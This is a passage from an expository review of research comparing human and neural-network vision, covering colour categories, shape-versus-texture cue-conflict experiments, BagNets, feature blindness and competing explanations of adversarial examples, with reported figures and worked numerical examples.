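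They first sorted each encoder's embeddings into clusters and compared these with the human categories, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings. For spheres, the encoders scored between 0.27 and 0.36 with overlapping margins of error, so they matched the human categories about equally well, but none matched them closely.

The second measure took partial membership into account. Two colours with similar memberships should have similar embeddings. But colours with similar memberships also tend to be physically close, and a network could do well simply by keeping close colours together. The researchers corrected for this with a partial correlation. If m stands for the encoder's similarities, f for the human memberships and l for plain distance in colour space, it is

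p = (ρ(m,f) − ρ(m,l) · ρ(f,l)) / √[(1 − ρ(m,l)²) · (1 − ρ(f,l)²)]

where each ρ is a rank correlation between two sets of similarities. To take invented numbers, suppose an encoder correlates 0.6 with the memberships and 0.7 with colour distance, and the last two correlate 0.8 with each other. Then p is only about 0.09, and most of the apparent agreement with people came from distance.

The encoders differed widely on this measure. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of pictures, scored highest for spheres, at 0.47, and a smaller version scored 0.46. No other encoder exceeded 0.28, and one that had learned from pictures and captions scored slightly below zero. This result makes sense, because filling in a patch requires its exact colour, which a network doesn't need to label a car. But the encoders also differed in training data, size and other respects, and Igali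 and Shamoi do not claim that the training task caused the gap.

The ranking also depends on which human judgements the networks are compared with. Igali and Shamoi mention an earlier comparison of sixteen networks, by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which a network trained on captions came closest to people's fine-grained judgements of similarity. In Igali and Shamoi's own tests on photographs, a probe of the caption-trained encoders identified the colour of the main object 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the colour of the background. For the masked autoencoders, the difference was close to zero. An encoder that associates colour with objects may be closer to how people use the concept, even if it does worse on isolated spheres.

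People also know what colour things usually are, and Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, tested this with a board game. The board has 480 coloured squares, and the player picks the one that best fits a word. The researchers used 100 words, from "banana" to "hope", and kept the answers of 316 people after excluding nine who reported colour-vision deficiencies. They also tested 162 models that embed pictures and text in a shared space. They counted the square whose embedding was closest to the word's as the model's choice.

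A choice counted as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to hold 95 per cent of human answers. When the researchers compared each person with the others, people failed 11 per cent of the time for foods, and the averages for different families of models ran from about 11 to 25 per cent. For popular culture, people failed 20 per cent of the time and the models between 19 and 41 per cent. For minerals, people failed 15 per cent of the time and one family of models less than 4 per cent. This lower rate does not mean that the family knows the colours of minerals better than people do, because a model that always picked the middle of the human answers would never fail, while individual people's answers scatter around that middle.

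The test also leaves out lightness, because the researchers compared colours on a chart that records only hue and saturation. Orange and brown can have the same position on it, so a model could confuse them without penalty. Agreement in this game is therefore a looser standard than agreement on the 330 chips.

For "apple", people chose red, but the models most often chose a greyish blue, as they did for "toad" and "axolotl". To test whether this was a default, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave the models 16 inputs with no colour of their own, such as numbers, made-up words and random strings. According to their table, 45 of the 162 models mostly chose that greyish blue and another 44 mostly chose a stronger colour, though a passage in the text divides the models differently. A model that defaults to blue will get "winter" right, since people also chose blue for it, but it would give much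 the same answer to a string of random letters.

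## Pictures in which an animal's shape and its fur disagree

Fur is a surface texture, and people usually name things by their shape even when the texture doesn't match. They still recognize a shaved cat as a cat, and they call a fur-covered teacup a teacup. Outline and fur occur together in ordinary photographs, so to test whether networks also rely more on shape, researchers make pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another.

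### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and were then the standard image classifiers. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. They also collected 48 pictures of surfaces, three per category. The animal surfaces were patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

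They then merged the pictures in pairs by style transfer, which uses a trained network to alter a picture step by step. The altered picture must produce roughly the same activations in the network as the object photograph, which preserves the layout. It must also match the surface picture in how strongly features occur together, wherever they occur, which reproduces the texture. The result may be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures but excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and surface came from the same category.

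Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The researchers counted how often each observer chose the category of the shape or that of the texture, and computed

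shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, followed by a lemur and a black swan. Even when the researchers told ten people to ignore the shapes and classify the pictures by texture, their answers still showed a substantial shape bias.

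The networks' bias towards texture came largely from their training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

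These results concern the concept of a cat more than the concept of fur. The task was to name the object, and a cat's outline filled with elephant skin has no fur. A network that answers "elephant" may have identified the surface correctly but given it more weight than a person would. To test the concept of fur, researchers would show the same kind of picture but ask whether the object is furry. People would presumably then judge by the surface too.

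### Answers that disappear from the measure

Suppose a network sees 1,000 of these pictures and gives 150 shape answers, 450 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25 per cent, because the measure leaves out the 400. A network that gave 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 940 that matched neither would also score 25 per cent, although it recognises almost nothing. Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of such failures next to their main result and noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks, but later studies often quote only the ratio.

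In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of allowed labels affects results for a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could choose among all their labels, their answers matched the shape 4 per cent of the time, the texture 21 per cent and neither 75 per cent. When only a short list of labels counted, as is usual in this test, they matched the shape 20 per cent of the time and the texture 30 per cent. A network with exactly these averages would have a shape bias of 16 per cent with all labels and 40 per cent with the short list.

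The pictures are also unclear to people. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in them. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People had recognised almost all of the original surface pictures, so the merging must have removed much of the information. Some of the 95.9 per cent may therefore reflect textures that people could not make out.

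### Networks that see only small patches

A network can rely on local patterns only if they contain enough information to identify objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They changed ResNet-50 so that it processes each picture, 224 pixels wide, as a collection of small squares 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network, which they called a BagNet, computes a score for every label from each square alone, then averages the scores over the whole picture. It ignores where the squares are, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

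Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was 80.5 per cent with squares 17 pixels wide, about the same as AlexNet's, and 87.6 per cent with squares 33 pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93 per cent.

Because the scores add up, the researchers could see which squares mattered. In pictures of animals, those squares often showed eyes or legs. The network recognised flamingos by their beaks. It recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. In Freiesleben's terms, the fingers are a spurious cue.

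BagNets show that local patterns are enough for ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use something else. To test this, Brendel and Bethge gave ordinary networks pictures scrambled in a way that roughly preserved local texture but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. Covering one part of a picture also had nearly the same effect on VGG-16 whether or not the researchers covered other parts more than 30 pixels away. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, so a BagNet is a better model of VGG-16 than of those networks.

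However, a local pattern can be a piece of shape rather than a texture, since a square 33 pixels wide may contain an entire eye or the tip of an ear. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on their repainted pictures, where texture was useless. The version with 9-pixel squares reached 10 per cent accuracy, and the one with 33-pixel squares reached 49 per cent. Small pieces of shape evidently carry a good deal of information, so a network that labels cats from small squares could be using either fur or eyes.

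### Visible cues that people fail to learn

People and networks could differ only because they have seen different things. If so, they should come to rely on the same cues when they learn new categories from the same pictures. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this in *Feature blindness* with five invented categories of abstract figure, each figure made of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five bars. The arrangement of the bars, which served as the figure's shape, and one other cue both predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, the other cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

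In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training figures for one second each, guessed the category and then learned the right answer. Between blocks of training, they took tests without feedback. Some test figures combined the shape of one category with the non-shape cue of another. In others, the bars were scattered at random, so only the non-shape cue could help. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

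When shape and the other cue were both perfectly reliable, and the other cue was the patch, the bar or the patch size, people scored between 20 and 24 per cent on the scattered figures, so they had learned only the shape. The researchers then made shape less reliable by leaving it out of a fifth of the training figures, while the other cue remained perfect. People still went by shape, and scored 18 to 24 per cent without it. A ResNet-50 trained on the same kinds of figure relied almost exclusively on the more reliable cue. It did this even when it had first learned to favour shape from the repainted ImageNet pictures and the researchers had then frozen every layer except the last.

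The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When colour was as reliable as shape, 13 of the 25 people relied on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more reliable, 18 relied on it. Hardly anyone learned both cues, although a statistical model that made full use of the training figures learned both.

Competition from shape does not fully explain these failures. In a further experiment, shape did not predict the category, and each group of ten people had only one cue to learn.

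| Only reliable cue | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four cues. New participants did no better with the bar or the patch when they were told which cue to look for, shown examples and given three seconds per figure. Eyesight was not the problem, since people in a pilot study could point to where they had just seen a particular patch, with a median error of a quarter of its width.

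Malhotra and colleagues attribute the failures to limited mental resources. To learn that the colour of one bar matters, a person has to remember five colours, compare them with those of earlier figures in the same category and work out which one recurs. This probably exceeds what visual memory can hold, whereas a network has no comparable limit. They allow that people might learn some of these cues with much more practice. Participants also had a lifetime of experience in which shape was useful, and 300 figures are few by comparison. But the network's earlier training in shape did not hinder it in the same way.

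This is a problem for the argument that similar data will lead people and networks to the same concepts. Both had the same kind of pictures and the same labels but learned different cues. Networks can also learn patterns too faint for people to see, but these cues were plainly visible. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, people's concept of a cat depends partly on what is easy to remember, and training a classifier would not reproduce that.

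### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original experiment's conclusion. They object that the merged pictures transfer colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

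The objection about the background has good support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from only the background raised networks' shape-bias scores by as much as training on repainted pictures did. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias when they cut textures to an object's outline and left the background white.

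Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. This tests how much a network relies on each cue, rather than which cue it follows when they disagree. Suppose a network gives an animal 3 points for the right surface and 2 for the right outline, and chooses the animal with the most points. If a picture combines one animal's surface with another's outline, the network will choose the animal with the matching surface, even though it also uses outline.

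| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's outline with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat's outline with no recognisable surface | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's fur with no recognisable outline | 3 | 0 | Cat |

This network follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is zero. Yet its accuracy doesn't drop when the texture is removed, because the outline is enough when no other cue opposes it. Putting cues in conflict shows which one outweighs the other, but testing whether the network needs a cue requires removing it. If the network also needed at least 4 points to give any answer, it would depend on both cues, and its preference in a conflict would not show this.

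Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 pictures from 16 categories. People chose from written category names instead of icons. To disrupt the overall shape, the researchers cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller shapes such as heads. A filter smoothed surfaces while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

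| Alteration | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 3 × 3 | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled, 6 × 6 | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Surface smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older kind of network depends mainly on local shape, not texture. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the alterations are not equally strong. By their measurements, the filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 × 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes a cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

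It is safer to compare different observers on the same alteration. When the surface was smoothed, people lost about 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent. On these figures, the network depended on surface detail more than people did, but far less than a shape bias of 22 per cent suggests. People lost little accuracy under any alteration except the finest shuffling, and CLIP's results were similar. The dependence also varies with the subject matter. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

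Kim and colleagues also avoid putting shape and texture in conflict, but they object that Burgert's method does not fully account for fine texture. They prepared separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures and recorded where the correct label came in a network's full ranking. A first place counts as 1, a second as 1/2 and a hundredth as 1/100. The average for each cue is the network's sensitivity to it, which distinguishes a network that recognises neither cue from one that recognises both. ResNet-50's texture preference, or texture's share of its total sensitivity, was 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the merged ones.

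The lower figure depends partly on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues chose ten that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues when each is clear, but not which cue determines its answer for a cat, which has both a distinctive outline and fur.

### Models that also use language

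CLIP's results raise the question of whether learning from language makes a network rely on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed the merged pictures to models that answer questions about images and asked which of 16 options fitted best. The models' shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 per cent, well above ResNet-50's but below people's. GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the time, and these refusals are not counted in its score.

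Rewording the question changed which cue a model used. It moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two correct categories. Information about both cues must therefore reach the part of the model that produces the answer, so a low shape bias does not mean that a model cannot detect shape. In the original experiment, telling people to ignore shape similarly lowered their shape bias from 96 to about 70 per cent.

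These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer work also finds more use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. Models can also learn to use shape without language. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes that separated an object from its background usually still worked after the researchers replaced the textures with random ones, whether the models were trained with captions, with labels or with neither. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that the balance between shape and texture varies greatly between kinds of object, so a single percentage for 16 categories is a poor guide to how a network recognises cats.

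A model that makes more use of shape can still be misled by other cues. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell which object in a scene is farther away. Distant objects often appear higher in a picture, so the tests included rendered scenes in which going by height would give the wrong answer. On these scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.8 per cent of the time and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B only 7.4 per cent, both below chance. A model guessing at random would have scored at chance, so the 7.4 per cent score means that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was following height in the picture.

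## Networks trained on patterns people cannot see

People could see the cues in the merged pictures and the invented figures. A network could also label furry animals correctly using patterns too faint for anyone to notice. Most of the evidence on this comes from pictures that researchers have altered so slightly that people see no change.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The result looks the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. A program typically finds such a pattern with the same kind of calculation used in training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the network's weights. It calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, changes the pixels slightly to raise that score,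 and repeats this while keeping the change below a fixed limit.

Many researchers first attributed networks' mistakes on deliberately altered pictures to overfitting, which means learning accidental quirks of the training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), explains why this view lost support. A picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others too, even those with different architectures and training pictures, and they often give it the same wrong label. Overfitting doesn't explain this well, because separate networks are unlikely to learn the same accidental quirks.

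### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint changes carry real information about the label they produce. They tested this in five steps:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. They chose a new label for each training picture, for example "cat" for a dog, and altered the picture imperceptibly until the network gave it that label.
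3. They filed the altered picture under the new label, so that to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version of the collection, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of a picture gave no clue to its label. In the other, each old label always led to the same new one. If every dog was labeled "cat", for instance, a person who learned from the collection would mistake every ordinary dog for a cat.

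| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | Part of ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels fixed by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time. The new networks did far better, although only the faint changes connected their training pictures with useful labels. These changes must therefore resemble something in ordinary photographs of the category. The random version leaves a small doubt, because altering a dog towards "cat" might also add slightly visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues ruled out this explanation with the fixed version, in which a network that relied on visible content would have learned the wrong answers.

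In a companion experiment, the researchers removed the faint patterns from the training pictures. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which a program looks for the most harmful small change to each picture and trains the network on the changed picture. This training makes a network robust, meaning that small changes seldom alter its answers. The researchers then rebuilt each training picture from an unrelated photograph, adjusting the pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the original. A new network trained on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way was accurate on ordinary photographs and fairly robust. When the researchers used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The weakness to small changes therefore depends on the contents of the training pictures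 as well as the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks with five different architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures also most often made the same mistakes as the original network on altered pictures. This would happen if the networks had found the same faint patterns in their photographs.

### Useful and robustly useful features

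The definitions behind these experiments are simple, and Ilyas and colleagues use the furriness of a picture to illustrate what they mean by a feature. Let y be +1 for a picture with fur and −1 for one without. Let f(x) be the value of a feature for picture x, scaled so that over all pictures its mean is 0 and its variance 1. The feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. This is true of a feature that tends to be positive when there is fur and negative when there is none. Now let δ be any change from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to see. The feature is robustly useful if

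E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

so that it still points the right way on average after the most harmful permitted change to each picture. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is non-robust.

Suppose a picture contains 100 independent faint cues for fur. Each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.2 if the picture shows fur or −0.2 if it doesn't. A person who could read one cue and answered "fur" whenever it was positive would be right 58 per cent of the time. The average of all 100 cues has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same rule applied to the average is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If someone then shifts every cue by 0.4 towards the wrong answer, the two means swap, and the rule applied to the average is right only 2.3 per cent of the time.

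For comparison, the table also includes one strong, visible cue, such as a soft outline, with a mean of 2y and a standard deviation of 1.

| Feature | Right on ordinary pictures | Right after the shift | E[y f(x)] | E[min y f(x + δ)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faint cue | 58% | 42% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average of 100 faint cues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| One visible cue | 97.7% | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

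The shift is less than half of each cue's normal variation from picture to picture, so nobody could detect it by looking at a single cue. It causes so many errors because all the cues move in the harmful direction. If each moved by 0.4 in a random direction, the movements would mostly cancel, and the average would still be right about 97 per cent of the time.

On ordinary pictures, the visible cue and the average of the faint ones are equally useful, so ordinary training does not favour either. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to the picture, favours the visible cue. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Calling such a feature "fur", for example, would be easy to understand but would misdescribe what the network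 responds to.

### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in a very simple setting: weighted sums of pixel values that help to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The robust usefulness of a weighted sum is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the size of the permitted change to the picture. Goh broke the pictures down into basic patterns, from coarse to fine, and measured both quantities for each pattern. The fine patterns were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful, and no basic pattern was both useful and non-robust.

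However, Goh could make useful, non-robust features by combining patterns in two ways. The first was to pool many weak patterns that are largely uncorrelated with one another, as in the example with 100 cues. The second was to mix a useful, robust pattern with a useless one that tiny changes strongly affect. For instance, if someone adds a fragile, irrelevant quantity to a good measure of visible fur, the sum still tends to be higher for furry animals, but a tiny change can reverse this. The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about fur comes from the visible part. Goh regards this as a flaw in the definition.

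Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures of informative and irrelevant patterns, but reply that mixtures cannot explain their results. Altering a photograph of a dog towards "cat" would reverse only the irrelevant part of the mixture. The informative part would still indicate a dog, but the fixed scheme labelled the photograph "cat", so a network that learned from that part would fail on ordinary photographs. Their networks succeeded on ordinary photographs, so they must have found faint patterns that are informative in themselves.

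### Flaws in a single network

Other adversarial examples carry no information about the label they produce. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some by searching for changes that caused one ResNet-18 to give the wrong label while ten others, trained from different random weights, still gave the right one. He then tested the altered pictures on newly trained networks. With a limit on the total change, pictures made by the standard method, which has to fool only one network, produced the intended mistake 82.5 per cent of the time, and Nakkiran's did so 1.7 per cent of the time. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the figures were 52.1 and 0.8 per cent.

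Next he repeated the relabelling experiment, replacing each label with the next one on the list. A network that learns the faint patterns will label ordinary photographs correctly, while one that learns from visible content will give them the label after the correct one.

| How Nakkiran altered the training pictures | Correct label | Next label on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
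| His method, limit on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard method, limit on the total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| His method, limit on the total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his changes, the new network learned almost only the visible content. The standard changes did teach it something beyond that, though in one case it still followed the visible content more often. His percentages are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues because he allowed larger changes.

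Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the pictures contain no faint pattern. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 pictures that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabelled a tenth of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tell them apart even if someone shifts every pixel by 0.9. After one pass through the pictures, the network was robust too. But once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 reversed almost every answer.

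Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that their argument requires only that some do. They also took the result as support, because the examples that did not transfer to other networks were the ones a new network learned nothing from. Both positions can be right, and together they suggest a way to tell individual cases apart. An altered picture that misleads many separately trained networks probably exploits a regularity in their training photographs, while one that misleads only a single network probably exploits a flaw in that network's weights.

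Another of Nakkiran's objections, which is harder to answer, is that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all pictures that actually occur. For example, a feature could measure visible fur but reverse its sign whenever a certain minute pattern appears, one that no camera ever produces. On real photographs, this feature and one that only measures fur give the same results, so nothing in the photographs makes either one the true pattern. Whether a network ends up with a robust or a non-robust feature therefore depends partly on its design and training. The relabelling experiment still shows that informative faint patterns exist, but the definition alone does not identify them.

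Nakkiran also points out that someone could make a network learn the wrong labels by altering every training picture imperceptibly, even if all the labels in the training set were correct. From the published figures, he infers that a total change of 0.5 to each CIFAR-10 picture would lead a network to give a shifted label, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7 per cent of the time. Spread evenly, a change of this size would move each of the picture's 3,072 brightness values by less than 1 per cent of the full range.

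### Faint patterns inside visible ones

Any faint patterns in the photographs might be quirks of the collection, such as traces of a camera that someone happened to use for cats, or they might be fine details of the fur itself. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many are pieces of larger patterns that people do use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that these pieces look meaningless only when they appear alone.

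To test this, they combined the two experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on pictures relabelled so that only faint patterns could help predict the labels, and tested them on pictures that a program had rebuilt to contain the patterns a robust network uses. If faint and visible patterns were unrelated, rebuilding the visible ones would not restore the faint ones, and the networks would do no better than chance.

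After training with random new labels, a network was right on 21 to 23 per cent of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where chance is 10 per cent, and on 24 to 31 per cent of the rebuilt ImageNet pictures, where chance is 11 per cent. The ranges cover test sets built with robust networks of different strengths. After training with fixed new labels, where any use of visible patterns would lower the score, a network was right on 11 to 14 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 22 to 24 per cent of the ImageNet pictures. The advantage over chance on CIFAR-10 in this stricter test is small. The results also depend on how cleanly the program rebuilt the pictures, since it was meant to restore only what the robust network uses but could only approximate this.

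The faint patterns are less alien than they first appear, because a slight regularity in brightness along the hairs is a property of the fur itself, unlike a sofa in the same photograph. But a network that responds only to this regularity still differs from people. If someone adds the regularity to a photograph of a trout, the network will treat the trout as furry, while a person will still see scales.

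### Whether people perceive any of this

Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people can often guess what label a network will give to an adversarial picture. Most of their pictures were "fooling" pictures rather than photographs with faint changes. Fooling pictures are made of coloured shapes or static and resemble no familiar object, but a network labels them confidently. In the hardest version of the task, which offered 48 labels, about 90 per cent of participants matched the network more often than chance.

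*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. Guessing would produce one match in 48 on average, so the original analysis counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people with exactly one. By this method, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average person matched the network on about 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance. Much of the agreement on the others came from a few pictures that clearly looked like their labels, such as one labelled "chainlink fence".

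The remaining agreement may come from educated guesses. One picture showed a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. People can reach that answer by elimination if the other options have nothing orange or curved about them. Dujmović and colleagues therefore gave one group four options that all suited the picture, which for the orange curve were a lighter, a missile, a table lamp and a volcano. This group chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Another group, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. The network was more than 99 per cent confident in its labels, even though the competing options were among its 1,000 categories.

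These findings bear only indirectly on changes as faint as the panda's, because people could see most of the patterns but didn't interpret them as the network did. Buckner cites a closer case, in which Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to mislead people who had little time to look. People reportedly often mistook a cat in one photograph for a dog. So people may share some of a network's sensitivities under unusual conditions, but the reanalysis counts against the stronger idea that people generally see what networks respond to in adversarial pictures.

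### Interference between stored features

A rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the way a network stores its features. A layer can hold more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are active in any one picture. Activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it, but networks can learn thresholds that suppress this interference when it is of the usual size.

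Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial changes produce interference too large for these thresholds to filter out. As an invented example, suppose the direction for fur overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, such as wheels and brickwork, and the network ignores any fur signal below 0.2. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of those features adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to the fur signal, which the network ignores. An altered picture that activates all 100 by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the network responds as if the picture contained fur.

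As in the example with 100 cues, many small contributions add up here. But each of those cues carried some information about fur, whereas wheels and brickwork are connected with fur only by the way this network stores them. If adversarial changes work this way, they depend on a pattern in the network, not in the animals.

Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on very small networks that had to pass 100 input features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature absent more often, the networks packed more features into the 20 units and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though vulnerability dipped at the point where features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, so in these small networks packing and robustness each affected the other.

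Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They took versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training on ImageNet. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of one.

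They also found that a strong attack, which alters the picture in many small steps, raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks also cause mistakes, though less often, so an attack does not seem to need many extra active features to work.

The relabelling experiment is hard to explain on this account. If the faint changes worked only because of how one network stores its features, a second network trained on them should learn nothing about real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes work by activating combinations of features that are useful in their own right, and that the second network can learn from these combinations. They did not test this separately.

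*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) proposes that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference. In artificial settings with a known amount of superposition, the standard search for attacks found changes that aligned with those that should, in theory, be most effective given how the features overlap. Successful attacks on image classifiers also had the expected structure. The paper presents this mechanism as a complement to explanations based on the data.

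If the data shape the interference, the pattern does not come from the network alone. Fur and wheels rarely appear in the same photograph, so many networks might store them in overlapping directions. The overlap would then reflect the fact that the two seldom occur together in the world, but wheels would still not be evidence of fur.

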